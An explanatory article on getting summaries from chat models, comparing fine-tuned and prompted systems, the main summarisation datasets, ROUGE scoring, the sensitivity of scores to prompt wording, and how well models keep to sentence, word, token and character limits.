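# Prompting a chat model for summarisation: instructions, length limits, style constraints and fair comparison

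## Two ways to get a summary from a machine

Automatic summarisation turns a text into a shorter one that keeps the main points. An extractive system copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive system writes its own and may use words that never occur in the source. Most recent abstractive systems are language models, programs that read and write text as a series of tokens (words, or pieces of longer or rarer words). They choose each new token based on the ones before it.

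The older way to get a summary from a language model is to train it further on thousands of texts that already have summaries, which produces a fine-tuned summariser. The newer way is to give a general-purpose chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the text and an instruction, such as "Summarise this in two sentences". Researchers often run both kinds of system on the same test set and compare the scores. These scores are hard to interpret because the two systems have received very different information about what the summary should be like.

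### Training on pairs

BART and PEGASUS, two models from 2019 that later studies use as standard points of comparison, are both trained in two stages. The first stage needs no summaries. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) blanked out stretches of ordinary text, shuffled the sentences and trained BART to restore the original. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) chose an exercise closer to summarisation. They removed the sentences that overlapped most with the rest of a document and trained PEGASUS to write them back.

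The summaries come in at the second stage, fine-tuning. The model receives a document D and its reference summary, the existing summary that the dataset pairs with that document. At each position in the reference, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the document and the earlier part of the reference. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce

loss = − Σⱼ log p(sⱼ | D, s₁ … sⱼ₋₁)

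where sⱼ is the j-th token of the reference. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the exact token that the reference writer used. The end of the summary counts as a token too, so the model learns when to stop in the same way as it learns what to write. This is a narrow target. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *BRIO*, a model with zero loss would assign zero probability to every summary except the reference, including any that were just as good.

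Fine-tuning produces a system for one dataset. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS separately on 12 collections, and the version trained on office emails writes subject lines while the version trained on research papers writes abstracts. On six of the collections, 1,000 examples were enough to beat the best earlier results. Developers also set some length controls by hand. Lewis and colleagues tuned BART's minimum length, maximum length and length penalty on held-out examples from each dataset, so these settings outside the model also carried information about the reference summaries.

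### Working from an instruction

Prompting for summaries was crude at first. In 2019, researchers found that GPT-2, a model trained only to continue web text, would produce a rough summary if they typed "TL;DR" after an article. GPT-2 scored 8.27 on ROUGE-2, an overlap measure explained below, and BART later scored 21.28 on the same news dataset.

GPT-3 made prompting a respectable approach, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) supplied the terms for it. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without giving an example. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds a few. For summarisation, a worked example is a text with its finished summary. None of these prompts changes the model's weights. The examples influence the output only because they are part of the text that the model is continuing.

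Brown and colleagues wrote that zero-shot tasks are sometimes "unfairly hard", even for people. Someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash may understand the request and still not know which columns to include. Similarly, a bare request for a summary doesn't specify the length, the format, the level of detail or the reader.

Few-shot prompts can fill part of that gap, but examples take up space in the prompt. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested models with five example articles each, and had to pick articles of 50 to 150 tokens because the models of the time could take in so little text.

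The original GPT-3 was also bad at following instructions. It was trained to predict the next token of internet text, and an instruction on a web page is not always followed by text that carries it out. Instruction tuning addresses this by training a model on instructions paired with answers. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 language datasets in this form and trained a model on the mixture. When tested zero-shot on kinds of task left out of its training, the model beat the larger zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

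Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, also used human judgement. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

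Instruction tuning also outweighed model size in summarisation. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had people rate the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5. With a zero-shot prompt, an instruction-tuned model of about 350 million parameters averaged 4.02 on CNN/DailyMail, while the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 2.65. The larger model often failed to follow the instruction and wrote something irrelevant. These models are several years old, but later chat models have all had some instruction tuning.

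A chat model may have trained on some summaries. Summarisation made up 4.2% of the prompts in one of the datasets that Ouyang and colleagues used, for example. But the model lacks systematic training on the pairs of texts and summaries in the test dataset. Even that is an assumption with most commercial models, since their makers do not publish the full training data.

### The datasets and their styles

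Four datasets turn up in most of the comparisons. Each has its own idea of a summary.

| Dataset | Source texts | Where the reference comes from | Typical reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | About 313,000 news articles | Bullet-point highlights published with the article | CNN: 46 words, 3.6 sentences; Daily Mail: 55 words, 3.9 sentences |
| XSum | 226,711 BBC articles | The article's own introductory sentence | 23 words, 1 sentence |
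| SAMSum | 16,369 invented messenger chats | Written for the dataset by language experts | 30% of the chat's length, usually 1–3 sentences |
| DialogSum | 13,460 everyday spoken dialogues | Written for the dataset by annotators | 18% of the dialogue's length |

Nobody wrote the news references for the purpose of testing summarisers. The CNN and Daily Mail highlights sat beside the story on a web page, as separate points, and the dataset's makers strung them together. For XSum, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, took the sentence that introduces a BBC article, usually the work of the article's author, and made it the reference. The rest of the article became the input. (Both shortcuts cause quality problems, which matter later when prompted and fine-tuned systems meet.)

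The reference summaries in the two datasets also differ in how much they copy from the article. Narayan and colleagues found that about 54% of the two-word sequences in the references for both CNN and the Daily Mail do not occur in the article, compared with 83% for XSum. A system that lifts sentences from the article can therefore do well on CNN/Daily Mail but will do badly on XSum.

The dialogue sets have explicit rules. For *SAMSum Corpus*, Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues (2019) had linguists make up chats like the ones they wrote every day, with slang, typos and emoticons. Language experts then summarised each chat briefly, in the third person, with the speakers' names. The average chat has 94 tokens, and a typical reference summary for a chat of that length has about 28.

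*DialogSum* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) collected longer and more formal conversations, mostly from materials for learners of English. Annotators had to keep each summary under 20% of the dialogue's length, write formally from an observer's point of view, and mention important emotions and intentions. They used numbered tags for unnamed speakers. A chat model that doesn't know this convention might sensibly write "the customer" instead, which would fail to match the tag in the reference summary every time.

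Chen and colleagues also showed that little of one style carries over to the other. They trained the same kind of model on each dialogue set and tested it on the other one. The model trained on SAMSum scored 5.5 ROUGE-1 points lower on DialogSum than on SAMSum, and the model trained on DialogSum scored 4.2 points lower on SAMSum than on DialogSum. Some of that loss must come from differences between the conversations, so it is not a pure measure of summary style.

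### What training supplies and a prompt has to state

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) shows more cleanly how a summariser absorbs style from its training data. It compares BRIO, a fine-tuned summariser, with an instruction-tuned GPT-3 on 100 new CNN articles and 100 new BBC articles. The researchers used two versions of BRIO and gave neither a target length. The version trained on CNN/DailyMail wrote 3.7 sentences on average, and the one trained on XSum wrote one. They used the same GPT-3 model for both sets of articles, so they specified the length in the prompt. When asked for three sentences for CNN and one for the BBC, it averaged 2.9 and 1.0.

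A short instruction was enough to set the number of sentences in GPT-3's summaries, which BRIO had learned from its training set, but it did not reproduce the other effects of training. GPT-3's sentences for the CNN articles averaged 23.4 words, against 15.8 for BRIO, because the prompt limited the number of sentences but not their length. In BRIO's summaries, the share of words that did not occur in the article doubled from 12.1% for CNN to 24.6% for the BBC, in line with the more heavily reworded XSum references. GPT-3 was not prompted to reword more for the BBC, and its share was nearly the same for both, at 16.3% for CNN and 16.4% for the BBC.

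### Scoring a summary

The usual score is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. It counts what a system's summary shares with the reference. Suppose the two are:

- Reference: "Police arrested two men in Leeds" (6 words)
- System: "Two men were arrested in Leeds on Friday" (8 words)

ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, here "two", "men", "arrested", "in" and "Leeds". Recall is the share of the reference's words that the system recovered, 5 out of 6. Precision is the share of the system's words that match the reference, 5 out of 8. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both precision and recall are high.

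ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. The two sentences share only "two men" and "in Leeds", out of five pairs in the reference and seven in the system's output. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both sentences, with gaps allowed. Here that is the four words "two men in Leeds". "Arrested" is excluded because it comes before "two men" in one sentence and after it in the other.

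| Score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Papers usually report F1 multiplied by 100, so the ROUGE-1 score here would appear as 71. Adding "on Friday" lowers the system's precision even if the article gives the day, a small example of how length affects ROUGE.

A perfect ROUGE score would mean repeating the reference, and human summaries score far below that. For every test dialogue in DialogSum, three annotators wrote a summary under the same rules. Chen and colleagues scored these summaries against one another and got averages of 53.35 for ROUGE-1, 26.72 for ROUGE-2 and 50.84 for ROUGE-L. The fine-tuned BART, a 2019 model, scored 47.28 on ROUGE-1, only about six points below the human average.

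Some systems have also been trained on the metric used to evaluate them. Liu and colleagues had BART generate several candidate summaries for each article, ranked them by ROUGE against the reference, and trained BRIO to give the higher-ranked candidates more probability. BRIO scored 47.78 ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 44.29 for BART. The summaries may well have improved too, but the higher score is weak evidence of that because BRIO was trained on ROUGE.

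There was early reason to doubt that a higher ROUGE score means a better summary. Gliwa and colleagues had linguists rate 250 machine summaries as poor (−1), partial (0) or good (1). Summaries of chats had a higher ROUGE-1 than summaries of news (43.5 against 39.8) but much lower ratings (an average of −0.50 against 0.18).

The alternative is a human preference test, in which people see summaries of the same text from different systems, normally without being told which is which, and say which they like best. Goyal and colleagues showed three summaries of each article to three crowd workers, who picked the best and the worst. The researchers deliberately didn't define quality and instead asked what people would want to see while browsing the web. This is realistic, but it makes the measurement noisy. The system that won overall was the unanimous choice for fewer than 30% of the articles.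 Other studies ask for separate ratings of each summary, for example on whether it is faithful to the source and coherent.

A model judge is a language model that evaluates summaries in place of a human reader. It receives the source, one or more summaries and a set of criteria, and returns a score or a choice. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues is similar but was trained for this purpose on human rankings, whereas a judge is often a chat model with a prompt. Judges cost much less than human readers, but their verdicts also depend on a prompt.

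None of these measures accounts for the training examples or instructions each system was given. T0, an instruction-tuned model, makes a good test case because it works from a prompt, as GPT-3 does, but its training tasks included CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Goyal and colleagues found that T0 scored 44.20 on ROUGE-1 for XSum and GPT-3 scored 28.78. On Newsroom, a news collection missing from T0's training, GPT-3 led by 27.44 to 25.64. This is one dataset and a small margin, and the two models differ in other ways, but T0's fifteen-point lead disappeared on the one collection where it had no reference summaries to learn from. It is unclear what a difference in scores shows when one system has trained on two hundred thousand examples of the summary wanted and the other has had a line of instruction.

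## How a summarisation prompt is written

The earliest well-known summarisation prompt was "TL;DR:", which drew rough summaries from GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues tested it on CNN/DailyMail articles in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). The letters stand for "too long; didn't read", and people on web forums put them before a short version of a long post, so the model was likely to write a summary next.

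The cue set the task but not the length. The researchers had GPT-2 generate 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. At each step, the model chose at random between its two most probable tokens, which reduced repetition. The scores below are averages of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

| Summary | Average ROUGE |
|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
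| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the cue | 15.03 |

Adding "TL;DR:" after an article raised GPT-2's average ROUGE score by 6.4 points, but only to about the level of three sentences picked at random from the article. The output looked like a summary but often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

### The parts of a prompt

Later prompts have more parts. The table shows GPT-2's cue alongside templates from the two news studies of GPT-3 described above and from two studies of chat models. In *SummIt* (Zhang, Liu and Zhang, 2023), ChatGPT revised its own summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), several models wrote summaries and then judged them. Curly brackets mark where the researchers inserted text.

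| Study | Model | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues | GPT-2 | {article} TL;DR: |
| Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues | GPT-3 and others | Article: {article}. Summarize the article in three sentences. Summary: |
| Goyal and colleagues, CNN | GPT-3 | Article: {article} Summarize the above article in 3 sentences. |
| Goyal and colleagues, BBC | GPT-3 | Article: {article} Summarize the above article briefly in 1 sentence. |
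| Goyal and colleagues, CNN | T0 | Summarize the article below in 3 to 4 sentences? |
| Zhang, Liu and Zhang | ChatGPT | {examples} Please summarize the following document. {document} {format instructions} |
| *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, XSum | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 | Article: {article} Provide a one-sentence summary (no more than 30 words)… |

Nearly all the prompts use the verb "summarize" or the noun "summary". A more specific noun can imply conventions for the text. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks*, Aly, Soliman and AbdelAziz (2025) asked for "an abstract" of research articles. In *MÖVE*, a German benchmark for public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) asked for a "Regeste", the headnote of a Swiss court ruling. A prompt can also omit the verb, as in "In short, what's going on in this conversation?",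 one of the prompts Aly and colleagues tried on chats.

The source text needs a clear boundary, especially if it contains requests of its own, as letters and emails often do. Labels such as "Article:" and words such as "above" and "below" identify it. Ending the prompt with "Summary:" or "TL;DR:" helped models without instruction tuning, because a summary is the natural continuation of either label. The label matters less for a chat model, which already replies when the user's message ends.

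Most of the templates give the length in sentences. Goyal and colleagues added "briefly" for the BBC articles, but GPT-3's single sentences still averaged 27.7 words, against 20.2 for BRIO. The researchers did not report a run without "briefly", so its effect is unknown. A word limit, like the 30 in the last template, is more direct, though models do not always keep to it.

Some prompts also describe the reader or give the model a role. For EU laws, Dalerci and colleagues asked the model to act as an adviser who specialises in summarising legislation and to give the reader a full overview.

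Some instructions tell the model what to leave out. Dalerci and colleagues told models not to add information from outside the article, to guard against invented facts. Aly and colleagues ruled out the model's own interpretations. Other instructions exclude habits of phrasing, such as GPT-3's frequent use of openings like "The article discusses", which take up space in a short summary without telling the reader anything.

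The output format covers layout and any text around the summary. In *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), the prompt for GPT-3.5 specified a list with dashes. The prompt for Llama 2 specified a numbered list and included a template, with "First sentence" after the number 1 and so on.

Format affects scoring because a program usually treats everything the model returns as the summary. The prompts in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* contained the phrase "no other text" twice, but the researchers still had to remove openings like "Here are some highlights from the article." Leaving them in would have lowered ROUGE precision.

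Finally, a chat model can receive instructions in a system message, which applies to the whole conversation, and in a user message, which holds the immediate request. Zhang, Liu and Zhang used the system message for general rules, such as keeping the summary concise and following instructions without comment, and put the document and the request in the user message. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* puts the task and the limits in the system message and repeats the limits in the user message, after the article. The older GPT-3 templates have no such division because that model took a single block of text.

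### From a bare request to a full specification

Suppose a town council wants its residents' newsletter to include a summary of an 800-word news article about a new flood barrier. The simplest prompt is "Summarise this", followed by the article. A chat model will probably return something accurate, but it might be one sentence or three paragraphs with headings, and it might dwell on a political row that the newsletter doesn't need. Each addition below settles one of these choices.

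| Addition | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| "the news article between the lines marked START and END" | Where the source begins and ends |
| "in two sentences of at most 25 words each" | The number of sentences and their length |
| "for residents who have not followed the story" | How much background to explain |
| "Give the council's decision, the cost and the start date, if the article states them" | Which facts come first; the condition keeps the model from guessing a missing one |
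| "Use only facts from the article. Leave out quotations and past floods" | Outside information and material that would crowd out the main points |
| "Return only the summary, as plain text" | Headings, bullet points and introductory remarks |

Put together, the prompt reads:

> Summarise the news article between the lines marked START and END, in two sentences of at most 25 words each, for residents who have not followed the story. Give the council's decision, the cost and the start date, if the article states them. Use only facts from the article. Leave out quotations and past floods. Return only the summary, as plain text.

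If the council summarises articles every week, it can keep the general rules in the system message and send each new article, with its list of facts, in the user message.

### How much the wording matters

Much of the early research on prompt wording used tasks with one right answer. Sclar and colleagues in 2023 and Mizrahi and colleagues in 2024 found that rephrasing or reformatting a prompt could change a model's score considerably. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes work by Salinas and colleagues in which even extra spaces or polite phrases altered models' answers on classification tasks. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, relabelling the options from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

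Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, traced much of this instability to the scoring. They ran seven models on six question sets with 12 wordings of each prompt. They first scored the multiple-choice answers with a common automatic method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the options. Then they had a model judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one. For Gemma 2, a small open model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the wordings fell from 0.28 to 0.005 on the science questions. The average correlation between rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the automatic scoring recognised equivalent expressions, the rankings were stable under both methods.

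This matters for summarisation because ROUGE also matches words rigidly. If a new prompt leads the model to state the same facts in different words, the score changes. But better scoring would not remove all the variation, because a science question has the same answer however someone phrases it, while a different request for a summary can properly produce a different summary.

Aly and colleagues show how large the effect on ROUGE can be. They gave five prompts to six open models from 2023 and 2024, using 2,000 CNN/DailyMail articles. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

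| Prompt | Lowest score | Highest score | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Concise and comprehensive" summary, no length | 28.95 (Llama-2-7b) | 37.02 (Mistral-7B) | 29.44, fifth |
| "Direct and concise" abstract, no length | 32.29 (Llama-2-7b) | 37.87 (Llama-2-13b) | 35.31, fourth |
| Role of summariser, up to 3 sentences | 35.54 (Mixtral) | 37.44 (Mistral-7B) | 37.08, third |
| The same, up to 2 sentences | 35.26 (Gemma-7b) | 37.76 (Llama-2-70b) | 37.76, first |
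| Extractive summary, 2 sentences | 35.73 (Gemma-7b) | 38.19 (Llama-2-70b) | 38.19, first |

Llama-2-70b gained almost nine points between the first prompt and the last, while Mistral-7B's score varied by no more than 1.3 points across the prompts. A comparison using only the first prompt would suggest that Mistral-7B was far better than a model ten times its size.

Length probably explains much of the gain. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning where ROUGE requires exact matches, also includes precision and recall. Between the first and last prompts, Llama-2-7b's precision rose from 84.84 to 88.05 and its recall fell slightly, as usually happens when summaries get shorter. The third and fourth prompts are easier to compare fairly because only the number of sentences differs. Changing "3" to "2" changed each model's score by at most 1.5 points, but that was enough to put a different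 model first.

Controlled changes of this kind can show which part of a prompt causes an effect. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the process. Their system adds, removes or replaces one concept in a prompt, then checks whether the output meets a goal, such as keeping to a word count. The same edit can affect models differently. Irrelevant variables in a mathematics problem, for example, impaired GPT-5's performance but had little effect on Gemini 2.5's.

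More instructions do not always give a better summary. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried three prompts on BBC articles from early 2024. All three asked for two sentences. The second added a role ("You are a helpful summary assistant"), and the third added four requirements, such as using clear language and avoiding unnecessary details. They tested five models with 0.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, very small for chat models.

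The BERTScores of the two largest models varied by less than 0.6 points. When the researchers added the role, the score of the smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B, fell from 68.64 to 60.31, and its summaries grew from 65 words to 150. With the four requirements, the share of its summaries consistent with the article fell from 89.6% to 78.2%. Xu and colleagues recommend simple prompts for small models. The result is weak evidence about large chat models, which are much better at following several instructions at once.

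Dalerci and colleagues found the opposite trend in a broader test. They ran 15 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 850 summaries of EU laws with three prompts of increasing detail. The first was generic. (The paper prints it as "Translate the following text", which must be a slip for "Summarise", given how close its scores are to the others.) The second included the adviser's role, and the third asked for four sections modelled on the reference summaries. The average overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.673 to 0.681 and then to 0.694.

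The difference may be due to the kind of detail added. Xu and colleagues added requirements that "summarise" already implies, such as capturing the main points, whereas the four sections gave the models new information about the summary wanted. The sections also made the output look more like the references. Moving from the generic prompt to the specific one raised BERTScore by 23% of the gap between the best and worst models, but raised a model judge's score for factual correctness by only 6% of that gap.

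The choice of prompt mattered much less than the choice of model in this test. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the three prompts, while the best and worst models differed by 0.242. The ranking still changed when the prompt did. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings and is 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.68. With 15 models, about 17 of the 105 pairs swapped order when the prompt changed. One model moved seven places. Most of the movement was among models with nearly equal scores in the middle of the table, and the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart.

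Current models are also sensitive to wording, at least on very open tasks. *AlienBench* (November 2026) has models describe an imaginary creature and scores the descriptions for novelty. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and 7.97 with one that asked what the creature looks like and how it lives. Summarising a news article is a far more constrained task than describing an imaginary creature, so wording probably affects news summaries less.

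The prompt for a model judge is another source of variation. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) analyses 50 judge prompts by six features, including role, length and choice of verb. None of these features consistently made different judge models agree more often, so there is no simple rule for wording a judge's prompt.

### Choosing a prompt on development examples

Researchers try several wordings because nobody can reliably predict which will work best. They run each on a small set of development examples, choose one, and test it on different articles. Zhang, Liu and Zhang did this with gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT in 2023. They tuned their prompts on 50 examples, ran each trial three times and averaged the results. For the main test, they randomly drew 1,000 articles from each of CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

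Averaging three runs reduces the effect of variation between runs, but it doesn't make 50 articles more representative. Suppose the difference between two prompts' scores varies from article to article with a standard deviation of 8 points. Over 50 articles, the average difference has a standard error of 8 ÷ √50, or about 1.1 points, so a prompt that leads by one point may just have suited those articles.

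Choosing a prompt on the test articles is worse, because the winning score then includes some of that luck. Aly and colleagues drew their samples from the test sets and printed only the prompts with the highest results, so their figures are probably a little too high. The figures still show how tuning affects a comparison. With the first prompt, the six models are 8.1 ROUGE-1 points apart. When each model uses its best prompt of the five, the gap shrinks to 1.5 points.

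In *SummIt*, ChatGPT writes a summary and a second copy of the model evaluates it. The evaluator chooses its feedback from a fixed list: add, remove or rephrase something, shorten the summary, or leave it alone. Zhang, Liu and Zhang found that this list worked much better than free-form advice. The cycle repeats until the evaluator recommends no further changes or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

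On CNN/DailyMail, these revisions lowered ROUGE-1 from 39.44 to 36.50 but raised a model judge's rating from 3.46 to 4.33 out of 5. That judge was the system's own evaluator, so the summaries had been revised to suit it. Human readers also preferred the revised summaries, picking them as the best 52% of the time, against 34% for ChatGPT's single attempt. But the evaluator continued to prompt changes after the summaries had stopped improving. When people checked the individual edits, only about 50–60% of those made after two or more rounds were improvements.

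## How well models keep to sentence, word and character limits

A length limit is the easiest part of a prompt to check, because a program can measure it. How often a model keeps to the limit depends heavily on the unit. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, tested this by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model from 2024, summarise 19,299 video transcripts with targets in sentences, bullet points, words, characters and tokens. The transcripts ran from a few hundred words to more than ten thousand.

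### One model, five units

For sentences and bullet points, the researchers reported exact match, the share of summaries with precisely the requested number. For the smaller units they reported length compliance, the share within 10% of the target:

length compliance = (number of summaries with |L − T| ≤ 0.1 × T) ÷ (number of summaries)

where L is the summary's length and T is the target. A 50-word target therefore accepts 45 to 55 words, and a 200-word target accepts 180 to 220. Using compliance for sentences would have changed nothing, since 10% of eight sentences is less than one sentence.

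| Requested length | On target | Average in that unit | Average in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 99.2% | 1.01 | 50.5 |
| 2 sentences | 99.0% | 2.01 | 70.6 |
| 3 sentences | 98.6% | 3.01 | 91.5 |
| 5 sentences | 96.1% | 4.99 | 126.4 |
| 8 sentences | 84.6% | 7.88 | 173.5 |
| 3 bullet points | 99.8% | 3.00 | 154.5 |
| 5 bullet points | 99.8% | 5.00 | 200.5 |
| 8 bullet points | 98.8% | 8.00 | 220.7 |
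| 50 words | 79.7% | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| 100 words | 84.0% | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| 150 words | 55.6% | 136.9 | 136.9 |
| 200 words | 26.8% | 169.8 | 169.8 |
| 50 tokens | 0.8% | 136.4 | 109.4 |
| 100 tokens | 8.1% | 162.1 | 131.4 |
| 150 tokens | 21.7% | 202.4 | 166.1 |
| 200 tokens | 24.1% | 218.0 | 179.5 |
| 150 characters | 7.0% | 269 | 42.0 |
| 300 characters | 23.8% | 386 | 61.1 |
| 500 characters | 26.4% | 479 | 76.3 |

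Llama 3 almost always wrote the right number of sentences or bullet points, although it was less reliable at eight sentences. It was fairly good at meeting short word targets. With a 50-word target, about a fifth of the summaries missed it by more than 10%, but the average miss was only 3.5 words. With targets above roughly 125 words, it tended to stop early, and at 200 words it fell 30 words short on average.

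Token targets had little effect on summary length. When the target rose fourfold, from 50 to 200 tokens, the summaries grew by only 60%. With a 150-character target, the typical summary was nearly twice as long as requested. With a 500-character target, the average was much closer, at 479 characters, but individual summaries missed widely in both directions, typically by 116 characters.

The results on news were similar. When the target for each CNN/DailyMail article was the length of its reference summary, 67.7% of the summaries met word targets, 17.7% met character targets and 3.3% met token targets.

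Even a word count depends on how words are defined. The program in this study split words at apostrophes and hyphens, so it counted "don't" as two words, while a word processor would count it as one. A summary near the edge of the allowed range could therefore pass under one count and fail under the other.

Retkowski and Waibel repeated the tests on five other open models from 2024. Llama 3.1, which is the same size as Llama 3 and a few months newer, complied with 91.7% of the 50-word requests and 67.2% of the 200-word ones. Mistral-Nemo complied with only 14.5% and 28.1%. Gemma 2 got stuck in loops on transcripts longer than about 3,000 words, which raised its average miss on word targets to around 150 words. None of the five complied with more than 15.3% of the 50-token requests or 35.0% of the 150-character ones. Models generally did better with word targets than token targets, but Gemma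 2 did better with tokens at 150 and 200.

### What a sentence limit leaves open

A model can obey a sentence limit and still write far more than the user wanted. When asked to summarise a transcript in one sentence, Llama 3 wrote a 50-word sentence. When asked for 50 words, it wrote a summary of about the same length, but split it into an average of 2.6 sentences of about 20 words each.

Sentences got shorter as the sentence limit rose, averaging 35.2 words in two-sentence summaries, 25.4 in five-sentence summaries and 22.0 in eight-sentence summaries. An eight-sentence summary was so only about three and a half times as long as a one-sentence summary. Bullet points also got shorter, from an average of 51.6 words in lists of three, the length of a short paragraph, to 27.7 in lists of eight.

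This is why the newsletter prompt in the previous section specified two sentences "of at most 25 words each". GPT-3 also wrote long sentences in Goyal and colleagues' tests, even though it met the sentence limit about 98% of the time.

### "Short", "concise" and "long"

Many people ask for a "short" summary without giving a numeric limit. Retkowski and Waibel tested eight words of this kind on the same transcripts and compared the resulting summaries with those from a prompt that didn't mention length.

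| Word in the prompt | Average words | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 162 | 59 |
| short | 127 | 45 |
| concise | 133 | 48 |
| brief | 136 | 50 |
| moderate | 162 | 52 |
| medium-length | 185 | 55 |
| comprehensive | 273 | 72 |
| verbose | 336 | 92 |
| long | 343 | 84 |

Asking for a "short", "moderate" or "long" summary changed its length in the expected order, but unevenly. "Short" cut the model's usual length by only about a fifth, "moderate" left the average unchanged, and "long" more than doubled it. The model varied the number of sentences, from 5.6 for "short" to 14.8 for "long", but kept sentences at 23 to 26 words.

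The wide spread within each row makes these words a poor substitute for a number. A "short" summary one standard deviation above the average has 172 words, which is longer than the typical summary with no length instruction. The averages also come from only one model and one set of transcripts. "Short" presumably works relative to what a model would otherwise write, so it could produce a very different length with another model or other transcripts.

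### Temperature

Chance also affects length, because a model usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. At a low setting of a parameter called temperature, the model nearly always picks one of the most likely tokens, and at a higher temperature it picks unlikely tokens more often.

With a 50-word target, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the standard deviation of Llama 3's summary lengths from 11 to 24 words. The average length rose from 50.9 to 55.0 words, and compliance fell from 79.2% to 71.7%. Since most summaries were still within five words of the target, the larger spread must come mainly from a minority that far exceeded it.

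These figures are for an ordinary prompt. The researchers also tried a prefilled reply, in which they wrote the opening of the model's answer, restating the requested length, and the model continued it. With the prefilled reply, the standard deviation stayed at about 5 words at every temperature, and compliance fell only from 80.4% to 78.8%. The large table above comes from runs with a prefilled reply at a temperature of 0.7, so an ordinary prompt would have given somewhat lower figures. At 50 words and the same temperature, for example, compliance with an ordinary prompt was 75.6%.

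Temperature had less effect on whether summaries kept to one sentence. Without a prefilled reply, the share with exactly one sentence fell from 98.8% at the lowest temperature to 95.2% at the highest.

### Why models miscount

A chat model writes one token at a time and cannot go back to trim what it has written. To finish at 200 words, it has to cover the main points and then produce the end-of-text token at the right moment. It is given no running word count, so it has to work out how much it has written from the text so far.

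Bullet points and sentences are easier for a model to count than words or characters. Every bullet point begins with a symbol, most sentences end with a full stop, and a summary contains only a few of either. Words are more numerous and don't match tokens one for one. Characters are the hardest to count, because the model receives each token as a number that doesn't spell out its letters.

Tokens are the odd case, since they are the units in which the model actually works. In 2024, Anthropic's *Reducing latency*, a page of advice for developers, recommended sentence or paragraph limits over word limits on the grounds that language models "count tokens instead of words". The advice fits the results above but the explanation doesn't. A model that kept an accurate count of tokens should have done well on token targets, and Llama 3 did worse on them than on words. A likelier reason is that people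 seldom describe the length of a text in tokens, so the training data has few examples linking "50 tokens" to a passage of that size. (By November 2026 Anthropic had dropped the warning about word limits from the page.)

In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small open models write 1,000 summaries of US government reports, each with a random target between 100 and 400 tokens. To test counting directly, they then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens it contained. All three models' estimates got worse as the summaries got longer, and the same was true for words and sentences.

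They also measured how far the models missed the lengths requested in prompts, using wider ranges of targets than Retkowski and Waibel.

| Model | Average miss, 100–400 tokens | Average miss, 100–400 words | Average miss, 5–30 sentences | Exactly the right number of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58 | 71 | 15.9 | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 61 | 3.8 | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 109 | 33 | 2.9 | 47% |

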